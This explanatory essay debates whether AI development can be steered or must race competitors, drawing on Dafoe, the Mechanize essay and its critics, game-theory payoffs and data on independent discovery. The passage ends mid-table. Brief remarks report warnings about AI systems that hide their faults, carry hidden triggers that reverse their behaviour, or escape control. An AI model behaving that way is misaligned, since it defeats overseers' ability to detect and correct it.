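# Can Humans Steer Technological Progress, or Must They Keep Pace with Competitors?

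## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Social constructivism is the opposing view that people's interests, ideas and decisions shape which technologies exist and what form they take. Scholars have debated the two for more than half a century, mostly among themselves. The debate interests more people when rivals are working on the same invention, because determinism then seems to imply that the invention is coming anyway, so a company or country should develop it as fast as its rivals do.

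The advice to keep pace is now familiar in artificial intelligence (AI). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that machines that replace human workers are inevitable, and that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten them or wait for others to do so. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their opponents reply that societies have steered technology before, or that racing makes people accept risks of catastrophe that are not worth taking.

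### Four claims

The two sides often talk past each other, because at least four claims are in play:

- The technology will arrive whatever anyone does.
- Competition forces everyone to adopt it.
- Therefore one should keep pace.
- Racers give too little weight to catastrophe.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A technology can arrive without competition forcing anyone to use it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, gives the example of the wheel, which the peoples of Mesoamerica put on children's toys, though they built no carts. (Some historians blame the lack of draught animals; Drago answers that people can push a cart.) The example shows freedom from competition only while no stronger competitor was near, since the Spanish arrived in 1519 and the Aztecs soon lost the power to choose.

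Competition may also force everyone to adopt a technology eventually without making it wise to match rivals step for step. A country that adopts it five years after its rival has still adopted it. The pressure to adopt a technology also doesn't make the technology good. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose writer professes to be a "technodeterminist", accepts that technology largely determines what a society is like, but finds no real argument in the Mechanize essay that a fully automated world would be a good one. *human agency at stake* grants that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what curtails human agency.

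Finally, keeping pace can be a state's best option even when it has counted the risk of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a case in which the United States is close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, two outcomes it considers equally bad. It races because racing carries the lower risk. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than losing a contest between states will still say that it weighed the 10% wrongly, but that is a disagreement about whose losses count. A racer who thinks the chance is 1% when it is 10% is making a different mistake, which different evidence would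 expose.

Refuting one claim does not refute the others, either. Two countries could race recklessly towards a machine that turns out to be impossible.

### What steering can mean

Steering means deliberately changing whether, when, in what order, in what form or under what conditions a technology arrives. People who deny that anyone can steer tend to be thinking of whether it arrives at all, but fewer people are asking to prevent a technology permanently than one might suppose. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The ban would last only until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and the public backs it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), so the statement is a demand about when and under what conditions superintelligence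 arrives.

Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones relative to dangerous ones, rather than stopping progress. Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the seatbelt as an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A seatbelt doesn't require a combustion engine, so in principle someone could have developed it before cars spread. A vaccine that exists before an epidemic is another example. On the form technologies take, Dafoe cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that nuclear power needs central control and a security apparatus, while wind and solar power suit a decentralised politics.

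A common concession is that a technology "can only be delayed". Barnett and colleagues make it in a passage that Drago quotes, saying that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, but not to forgo it. Delay changes when a technology arrives, and regulation changes the conditions of its use. Delay can also change the order in which technologies arrive. If people can hold technology A back by five years, and technology B does not depend on A, then B can arrive first. That fits badly with another claim in Barnett and colleagues' essay, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. The two claims are consistent only if delays are always short or affect all technologies equally.

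Some critics of determinism are also dismissive of delay. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) criticizes people who accept AI as inevitable for only trying to moderate or postpone its harms. Whether postponing harms is a small ambition depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time.

Dafoe, who thinks work on AI safety is well worth funding, gave 80,000 Hours good reasons to doubt that changing the order in which technologies are developed is easy. Somebody has to find two viable paths when a little extra effort can still decide between them, and then foresee where each one leads. Anyone who reliably knew the next viable step could build a business on it. The market may also supply the safer technology without help. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements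 of its answers, but the method also made AI assistants into better products. Dafoe suggested, as a guess for the sake of argument, that it might have come two years later without those researchers. A two-year difference could still matter a lot if it came at a critical time.

### How the argument arose

Earlier theorists wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Jacques Ellul called this force *la technique*, the rule of whatever is most functional, and thought people choose, but under pressure. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people merely serve, and Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous.

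A later generation of scholars looked for this force in the detailed record and instead found people with interests and rival ideas. Several bicycle designs competed early on, for example, and nobody knew what a bicycle would end up looking like. *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx, who summarized the constructivist view in 2010: "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Scholars came to use "determinism" as a criticism of other people's views. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that when he wanted to explain long-run patterns in technology, his doctoral department at Cornell said that no serious person believed in determinism. His own explanation was that the patterns result from selection through competition between groups.

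Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Winner's 1980 argument that people have the most latitude of choice when they first introduce a technology, and less as equipment, investment and habit build up around it. This view does not fit fully on either side of the debate. One of Winner's cases was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared, and many people dismissed those who objected as enemies of progress. Dotson (2015) examined how citizens come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, and how that belief affects democracy.

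AI has brought determinism back. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It finds that both present artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, as where history was already heading, even though particular firms and investors are deciding to build it. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, whose 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The stories told there about AI's future made rival approaches to governing it look infeasible, or even anti-American. These findings are a good reason to check who benefits from claims of inevitability, but they have no bearing on whether the claims are true. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is fairer to the determinists. It credits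 them with taking hard physical and energy constraints seriously, but faults them for understating how much institutions and interests shape the path technology takes.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) compares the main writers who expect AGI to transform society with the main writers who doubt it, and concludes that the two camps differ mostly in their views of history. Everyone in the debate has to take a position on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how long a period a forecast can cover, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove any of these positions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees past technologies as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that adds up to exponential growth, while the forecaster Theodore Modis sees the middle of a single S-curve in much the same data.

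Both habits of mind have produced wrong forecasts. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that the curve of technological progress would turn vertical by 2025. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini's method is interpretation, so "finding" is a slightly strong word for their result. The method also applies much better to forecasts about the whole course of history than to forecasts about the next three years, which events can check. If AGI does become inevitable, they say, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. AGI would then have arrived because people acted on that belief, which contradicts the claim that it will arrive "whatever anyone does".

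### Two games

Whether keeping pace is wise depends a lot on which game the rivals are playing. Suppose two sides each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows one side's payoffs, using made-up numbers.

| One side's choice | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 1 |
| Racing (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 2 |
| Racing (trust dilemma) | 2.5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Racing is therefore what game theorists call the dominant strategy. Both sides race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

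Now suppose the risk of disaster cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If the rival holds back, restraint is now the better choice (3 against 2.5), so when both sides are holding back, neither gains by starting to race. If the rival races, racing is still better (2 against 1). This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

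The payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 more than restraint at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concludes that any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes would solve only the stag hunt.

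*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma. A race makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but a system that can overpower every army is also the worst one to lose control of. The argument depends on whether governments accept this reasoning and believe that their rivals do too. In the American example above, the 20% measures distrust. At 5%, the same government, with the same fear of its own ASI, would hold back.

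A race may also not be a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 points per round if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe. If just one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the safe player gets 0.6. In a single round, two unsafe players therefore do better than two safe ones, a structure called Deadlock. The dilemma appears only because risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair therefore does better once the risk of disaster over the race exceeds about 13%.

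### Tail risk and expected loss

A tail risk is a small or uncertain chance of an extreme loss. The expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. For example, a 90% chance of a payoff of 4 and a 10% chance of a disaster worth −11 give an expected payoff of 3.6 − 1.1 = 2.5, rather than 4.

That calculation assumes the rival is unharmed. A shared catastrophe harms all competitors whoever causes it, so the other entries in the table fall too. With the same 10% risk, lagging alone drops from 1 to −0.2 and mutual racing from 2 to 0.7, and the game is still a trust dilemma. But if a race between two sides doubles the risk to 20%, mutual racing is worth −0.6, which is worse than lagging, so restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Nobody knows the actual risk, and in this example an increase of ten percentage points is enough to remove the case for keeping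 pace.

Roussel and colleagues find the same broad pattern in a fuller model of two states: as the perceived cost of losing control of ASI rises relative to the prize, a race can give way to a trust dilemma and then to mutual restraint. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. They get there from surveys of researchers, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5%, while between 38% and 51.4% of respondents in a pool of more than 2,700 put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. So the 15% is a judgement about other people's judgements. It may be the best available, but nobody has observed a frequency. (The paper is a preprint that has not had peer review, and two of its authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute.)

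### What the evidence can settle

Counts of multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same invention, help show whether a technology would have arrived without any particular inventor. They provide little evidence about inventions that nobody made, since those leave nothing to count. Drago also complains that the determinist thesis is unfalsifiable. If a society never puts wheels on a cart, determinists can extend the deadline, and if a society gives a technology up, they can say that it offered no decisive advantage. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to a constructivist who, after the fact, finds a choice behind every outcome. A test has to set the deadline and define "advantage" beforehand.

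The conclusions people draw from historical cases depend on the scale they study. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study technology close up tend to conclude that people choose, while scholars who study long periods and whole societies tend to conclude that they have little choice. He compared the second group to someone who notices that high tides follow the Moon but can't yet explain why. Wars are common over a thousand years but rare in any one decade, so a historian who follows a single workshop for ten years will probably never see military competition at work. One case of lasting refusal refutes the claim that refusal never lasts, but it doesn't show how often refusal succeeds. A refusal that eventually collapsed is still evidence that delay is possible.

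Mathematical models show what follows from a set of payoffs. They can refute the claim that racing is always rational, as the small table above does, but they cannot show which payoffs a government actually has in mind. Roussel and colleagues caution that game theory identifies stable outcomes without predicting what the other player will do.

Experiments can change one thing at a time, such as whether a player is ahead or behind, and so test whether rivalry itself makes people careless. But the players are individuals with little to lose, so it is hard to generalize from them to governments and AI companies. Evidence from real competitors avoids that problem. When AI developers paused training over safety in 2026, they showed that a company in a race can stop for a while, but not that stopping was wise or that the same company would stop if a rival were a month from winning.

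The size of the tail risk is the hardest thing to learn from any of this evidence. If ten races each carry an independent 5% chance of disaster, there is about a 60% chance that all ten end well, so a record without disasters is weak evidence that the races were safe.

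## The theory that competition selects technologies

Allan Dafoe started from a puzzle about long-run trends. He told 80,000 Hours that after the Second World War, Germany and Japan recovered in less than a decade and returned to their old paths of economic growth. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that people could predict it years ahead. Over longer periods, transport gets faster, buildings get taller and societies use more energy. This regularity would be surprising if history were only the sum of what people try to do, because people want different things. Some trends even made life worse for most people who lived through them. Farming spread almost everywhere, even though it probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

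Dafoe's explanation, published in 2015, is that rivalry between groups selects technologies. He calls it military-economic adaptationism; military-economic selection is a plainer name.

### Free choices and the filters above them

The theory starts from free choice. Anyone can make a new kind of art, but someone who wants that art to be everywhere needs money and must avoid provoking too much opposition. The same goes for what Dafoe calls a way of living, a society's combination of tools, institutions and habits. A way of living takes resources to maintain and more to spread, so it has to survive economic competition. It also has to survive military competition, because a prosperous society can still lose everything to a stronger neighbour, in this century or a later one. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe ranked the natural environment above both kinds of competition, since a society can beat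 its rivals and still ruin the land it lives on.

When a new technology appears, most groups can choose whether to adopt it. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. The technology spreads either way, by imitation or by replacement. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

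This kind of selection favours whatever helps a group win, which may not be what its members want. For example, an acre of farmland feeds more people than an acre of forest, so a farming society could send more people to fight even if each was less healthy.

### Adapting before the pressure arrives

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that nobody there sets housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but said that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

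Competition can also influence people who never experience it directly, through what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, an idea he took from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the bad ones there, rather than building planes to see which ones crash. In the same way, a government can imagine losing a war and reform its army in peacetime, and a company can buy a machine before a competitor's lower prices force it to.

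This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. When a minister says that the country must modernise or fall behind, a determinist sees a forecast of competitive pressure and a constructivist an ideology of national greatness. Dafoe admits that both readings are possible. Engineers eventually fly the plane and learn whether the wind tunnel results were accurate. But a government that arms against an imagined attack may never find out whether the attack would have come, so it can adapt to a pressure that doesn't exist.

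Vicarious selection also helps to explain why close-up studies find choice where large-scale studies find necessity. The minutes of a meeting record people arguing over ideas, but may not mention the rival who made the argument urgent. Dafoe makes an analogy with scientists who study how wind and thrown rocks make waves, who would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's influence on the tides just because nobody has found the mechanism. He proposes military-economic selection as the missing mechanism for long-run history. The analogy somewhat overstates how well we can test claims about history, though, because people can observe tides every day on any coast, whereas there is only one human history, and societies have copied each other through much of it.

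### When the theory leaves little freedom

Dafoe's example of a choice with a time limit comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain began with small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the British idea of democracy because localities controlled them. Under the strain of war, the country decided it could no longer afford this arrangement and moved towards a national grid. In the interview, Dafoe placed the change around the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the grid, so the First World War fits better.

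In this case, political preference delayed the cheaper system for decades but didn't prevent it. Competitive pressure to cut costs favoured a grid, but politics decided who owned the power stations. Local councils and companies still owned them after the new board connected them, until nationalisation in 1948.

The theory predicts little freedom when:

- the technology gives a large advantage, and gives it soon;
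- a rival already has it or is about to get it;
- that rival can reach the society that refuses it, whether by trade or by force;
- nothing else does the same job nearly as well.

According to the theory, a society has much more freedom to steer technology if it is remote or well defended (Tokugawa Japan is Dafoe's main example), over a short period, or where a technology adds little to wealth or power. Dafoe doesn't quantify these conditions, so the theory can be used to rank cases by how much freedom people have, but not to predict how many years a given society can refuse a technology.

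### The stronger thesis

Barnett and colleagues go much further. In their October 2025 essay, they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor regardless.

Barnett and colleagues start from what they call the tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Telescopes required lens grinding, for example, and electric lighting required a way to generate electricity. They argue that people discover this tree and cannot choose its shape. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and isolated societies that ended up with similar technologies. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett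 and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They then explain the apparent exceptions. Countries could restrain nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. They conclude that restraint works only on technologies that people can easily do without.

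Mechanize's founders argue that AI is the hardest technology to restrain because a machine can in principle do any task, so a country that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. They say countries can't settle for AI that only assists workers either. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Full automation is more competitive in the long run, so somebody will build it. The essay adds that this would be good, and closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The company is working towards the automation its founders call inevitable and needs recruits, which is a reason to read the argument carefully, though it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

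One weak point is the claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Prerequisites fix only part of the order. Telescopes need lenses and electric lights need generators, but telescopes and electric lights don't need each other, so prerequisites alone would have allowed electric lights to come first. To get a single order, Barnett and colleagues must assume that inventions appear almost as soon as their prerequisites exist. For example, they estimate that enough computing power to train the language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Dafoe similarly says that some of the key ideas behind neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, and that once computing was cheap, someone was likely to find them even if nobody had before. But if a technology can arrive at any time within a few years of becoming possible, two technologies that become possible at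 around the same time can arrive in either order.

### Where Dafoe stops short

Dafoe accepts more of this theory than most scholars of technology would. He thinks that people often overstate how far early choices lock in a technology. For instance, electric cars may have lost to petrol cars because petrol cars were better, and more investment a century ago might not have changed that.

Dafoe's mechanism acts on groups that adopt or refuse technologies, and it is only as strong as the competition between them. On his account, people who found a way to weaken that competition would regain some choice, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the result as fixed "regardless of what choices we make now". Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a globally coordinated humanity could cope even if researchers had solved only 90% of the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. People could trust such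 systems within certain limits and agree not to use them beyond those, though competition makes such an agreement hard.

He also draws nearly the opposite practical lesson. He wants those who hope to shape history to know where the system will resist change, so that they can focus on changes that will last. He does not urge people to hasten what is coming. His theory also does not imply that the winning technology is good for anybody, as farming shows.

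### What "only delay" rules out

By itself, the claim that people can only delay a technology rules out no outcome, because, as Drago complains, determinists can always extend the deadline. Barnett and colleagues extend it for human cloning. They argue that cloning would take many decades or even centuries to produce its benefits, so one generation of restraint is little evidence that people can do more than delay it. They may well be right, but then cloning isn't evidence for their view either.

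The essay provides the basis for a testable claim. It says that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when the advantages are quick and overwhelming, and notes that American controls on encryption collapsed within five years. One could therefore predict that if a technology promises an overwhelming advantage within ten years, and at least two rivals can afford to develop it, one of them will have it within twenty. To test this, judges would have to rate the advantage before they knew the outcome. This version could turn out to be false. It would also be much less useful as an argument for keeping pace, because someone who wants ten more years for safety work could accept all of it.

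Even when an outcome is inevitable, the time it takes and the route to it can vary greatly, and the route matters to the people who live through it. *Water Above the Ocean* points out that although water flows to the sea, some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, and that the Amish still live much as they choose within a modern economy. But the Amish are protected by a state with a very large army, so they are better evidence of tolerance than of escape from military competition. According to the essay, Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

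### Drago's reply

On 28 October 2025, Drago answered Mechanize's essay section by section. His term "technocalvinism" refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He thinks Mechanize's view similarly treats the future of technology as decided in advance and leaves people blameless for what they choose to build.

Drago argues against the fixed tree by listing technologies that societies lost, or could have developed but didn't. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states. These cases are serious problems for the claim that invention quickly follows its prerequisites.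 They are much less of a problem for Dafoe's theory, since he expects long gaps wherever competition is weak, and Drago says the stateless societies lacked the sort of competition that produces states.

His second argument is about substitutes. Renewable energy was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors paid for it anyway, and it became cheaper with scale until it could compete. A determinist can answer that this fits the Mechanize rule, because people can move away from fossil fuels now that a substitute exists. But people created that substitute on purpose, over decades, because they disliked the effects of fossil fuels. If a society can build its own substitutes, the exception that Barnett and colleagues allow is much larger than they suggest. The disagreement is then about how often this is possible. Energy may be an unusually easy case, because solar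 panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while nobody has found a harmless substitute for nuclear weapons.

Drago thinks that AI could have a substitute of this kind in tools that make workers better at their jobs instead of replacing them. He argues that people who fear losing their work will pay for such tools, and that having so many customers would help the makers learn quickly. He also hopes for powerful AI in narrow fields, and for personal systems that act only for their user. He has an interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds such personal systems. His case rests partly on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents can now do far more on their own. The Mechanize point about the thousand rooms is also hard to answer, because a better tool doesn't remove the bottleneck if the worker is the bottleneck. Drago's own warning adds a problem of timing,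 since people who have already lost their wages can't buy the tools that would have kept them employed.

Drago's last section is about whether full automation is desirable. He quotes an earlier article by Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, who guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize replies that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and would share the new wealth. Drago doubts that they would keep doing so for citizens whose work they no longer need, and points to oil states whose rulers neglect their people. This dispute matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to speed up automation, though it has no bearing on whether automation is coming.

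### Accidents of history

Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of Mechanize, argues that history is contingent. He says a few people at a few moments have far more influence than everyone else, so small differences at those moments can change the course of history. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. By his reasoning, the histories of different societies and technologies should diverge as such moments accumulate.

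*human agency at stake*, by a colleague of Lichkovski's, gives the best determinist answer. It argues that each technology serves a purpose and people keep looking for whatever serves it best, so chance affects when a technology is adopted far more than which one is. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but it lacked propulsion and lasting life support, and nothing came of the idea until much later. Printing took off in Europe first because movable type suited European alphabets far better than Chinese script. Digital type now handles both easily. On this view, people can still control who owns a technology and who benefits from it.

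Lichkovski's premise doesn't prove his conclusion. Whether small disturbances grow or fade depends on how strongly the system counteracts them, which is the subject of Dafoe's theory. If one inventor dies young, another may well file the patent a year later. But *human agency at stake* qualifies the determinist answer by saying that humanity will reach full automation unless a world cataclysm destroys it or throws it back to the Stone Age. For someone worried about tail risk, that exception is the case that matters most. Petrov's decision may have saved a great many lives, even if it had little effect on which machines people would eventually invent.

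### Belief and coordination

Drago says that people who really thought their cause inevitable wouldn't bother to work for it, but they may still want the technology sooner or want a share of the profits. Anyone who works to get it sooner, though, accepts that helping or refusing to help changes when it arrives. Drago argues that AI depends on unusually few people, citing Meta's reported offer of about $1.5 billion to one researcher. If so, persuading those few that refusal is pointless could make the technology arrive sooner. This argument weakens as AI systems take over more of the research.

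The belief that someone will build a technology whatever happens can also change what rivals do. In the trust dilemma set out earlier, each side would hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would too. If both sides come to hold this belief, their confidence drops below that level, and they race. In a prisoner's dilemma the belief changes nothing, because they would have raced anyway.

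Citizens may also stop trying to steer technology. *Challenging Convergences in Lay Thought and STS Practice* (Dotson, 2015) treats technological determinism as a psychological and cultural barrier to democratic control of technology. *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote that treating technology as an independent force relieves citizens of the burden of deciding. Dafoe worries that people with too much faith in choice will put their effort where the system cancels it out. People can make either mistake, and which does more harm depends on how steerable the technology is.

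The comparison to a stream also depends on humanity never being able to act together. Over the long run, humanity has become more able to do so, from bands to states to treaties, and a civilisation that coordinated well enough could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Military-economic selection gives some support to this hope, since groups that cooperate well tend to beat groups that don't. But it favours cooperation only within competing groups, and humanity as a whole has no rival civilisation that would defeat it for failing to coordinate. Shared catastrophes might punish that failure, but there would be no better-organised civilisation to take over afterwards.

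Timing is also a problem, because states took thousands of years to form and the people who want to steer AI may have a few decades or less. Dafoe thinks AI itself could help. Two negotiators could each give an AI delegate their private information, shut the delegates in a digital box, and let out only a proposed deal. Google DeepMind has also built a system that drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree about politics, and he said its drafts did better than those of human mediators. Yet he warned AI systems could be worse than people at cooperating with each other, because their goals may be stranger and a hidden trigger could reverse their behaviour. Tools for coordination will also be little help if they arrive after the dangerous systems.

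### Changing the order

A small group can pursue differential technological development by trying to bring a protective technology forward, without everyone else's cooperation. Dafoe includes safety devices such as the seatbelt, which spread decades after the car; defences such as vaccines; and substitutes, such as solar power developed early enough to displace coal. Drago compares the principle to building bigger shields without first building bigger arrows.

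Dafoe doubts that people can often spot two viable paths in time, and he thinks it is even harder to foresee where each one leads. People would have to predict the further technologies that grow out of each path and their side effects, and they have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of an invention.

Wiblin replied that AI safety avoids much of this problem. Nobody has to choose between a safe path and an unsafe one, because nearly everyone wants AI systems that do as they are told, and the aim is just to have more of that than the market would supply. Dafoe agreed that AI safety work is a good bet, but asked which of it the market would fail to supply in time. Companies will fix faults that annoy their customers, but they have less reason to prepare for a system that hides its faults, since no customer would notice them. Dafoe sees the best case for extra effort now in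 preparing for such a system, because it might first appear at the most dangerous moment.

Inventing a protective technology early doesn't ensure that people will use it. Many drivers didn't wear seatbelts until the law required it. Competition will spread a protective technology that gives its users an advantage, just as it spreads weapons. But if the technology slows its users down, companies that adopt it on their own lose ground to those that don't. Even when such a technology is invented early, it still needs a rule that binds all the competitors.

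## Statistics on independent invention and on adoption under rivalry

Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on inventions that several people made independently. If several people are about to make a discovery, losing one of them makes little difference. Sociologists have used the same argument for more than a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 multiple discoveries. For instance, Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at almost the same time.

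Robert Merton, another sociologist, later collected 264 cases and argued that independent discovery by more than one person is the norm. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought that discoveries with only one discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. His explanation was that a second scientist would have made the same discovery but stopped after hearing the news. Merton took scientists' anxiety about being first as a sign that he was right.

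Barnett and colleagues' comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish adds evidence from two societies that had no chance to copy each other.

### Why a list gives no rate

Ogburn and Thomas didn't count the discoveries that only one person made, so their list can't show how common multiples are. Their 150 multiples could be half of a pool of 300 discoveries, or one in a thousand of a pool of 150,000. The list probably also overrepresents famous discoveries, which are more likely than obscure ones to have several people looking for them.

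Merton's argument doesn't solve this problem. If every singleton is really a forestalled multiple, no discovery could ever count against the rule.

A list of things that the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common has the same fault. The Aztecs had no iron tools or carts, and a fair comparison would count such mismatches too. Very few civilisations developed in isolation, so even a complete count would give a small sample. Two societies that reached the same technology two thousand years apart would also count as a match, so the comparison doesn't help predict whether a technology will arrive this decade or next century.

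### Rates that researchers have measured

Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to count discoveries made only once as well as those made more than once. In the oldest, a 1966 survey by Warren Hagstrom, 63% of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project, which seems to support Merton less than the 63% does. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. The two survey figures are roughly consistent, since someone with a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

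Journals require structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. This leaves a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The bank keeps each structure confidential until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, so two teams that upload the same protein during that period haven't seen each other's structures there. Using a 2020 draft of a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, Clancy reports that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

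The published version, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. About 5% of the 67,297 projects were in a race. This share is higher than 2.9% partly because every race involves at least two projects. A team had about a 3% chance of losing to a rival between submitting a paper and publishing it. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed put that chance at 27% on average. Merton was right that scientists worry about being beaten, but in this field they overestimate the risk about ninefold, so their worry is a poor guide to how common multiples are.

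Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, and Clancy thinks the true rate is more like 2 to 3%. The words include "chromatin" and "exome", which other fields already used, so this is a rate of simultaneous borrowing, and the rate of simultaneous invention may be very different.

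Among 29.3 million biomedical papers, Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. The number of pairs is about 0.04% of the number of papers, but most papers could never have qualified, because both papers in a pair needed at least five citations and at least three papers citing them together had to be available in full. If only one paper in a hundred could meet those conditions, the rate among eligible papers would be nearly 4%.

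Patents give the lowest figure for independent invention. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with some 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of about 0.02%.

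Clancy generously treats every interference as a real case of simultaneous invention. However, an interference happened only when both applicants pressed overlapping claims, so the count leaves out anyone who saw the rival patent and gave up, or whose application was rejected in ordinary examination. Another of Clancy's estimates includes some of these people. Examiners cited about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents as grounds for rejecting a later application over the following decade or so. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and continue. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections ended the application, which implies that up to 8% of patents were reinvented per decade, or about 0.8% a year. He rightly puts little weight on this number, since it may include people who knowingly adapted an existing invention and failed to make it different enough.

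### Twenty years without the discoverer

Clancy wants to know what would have happened if the person who made a discovery had not been there. If the probability that somebody else makes it is *p* every year, the chance that nobody has made it after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Nobody within 5 years | Nobody within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% |
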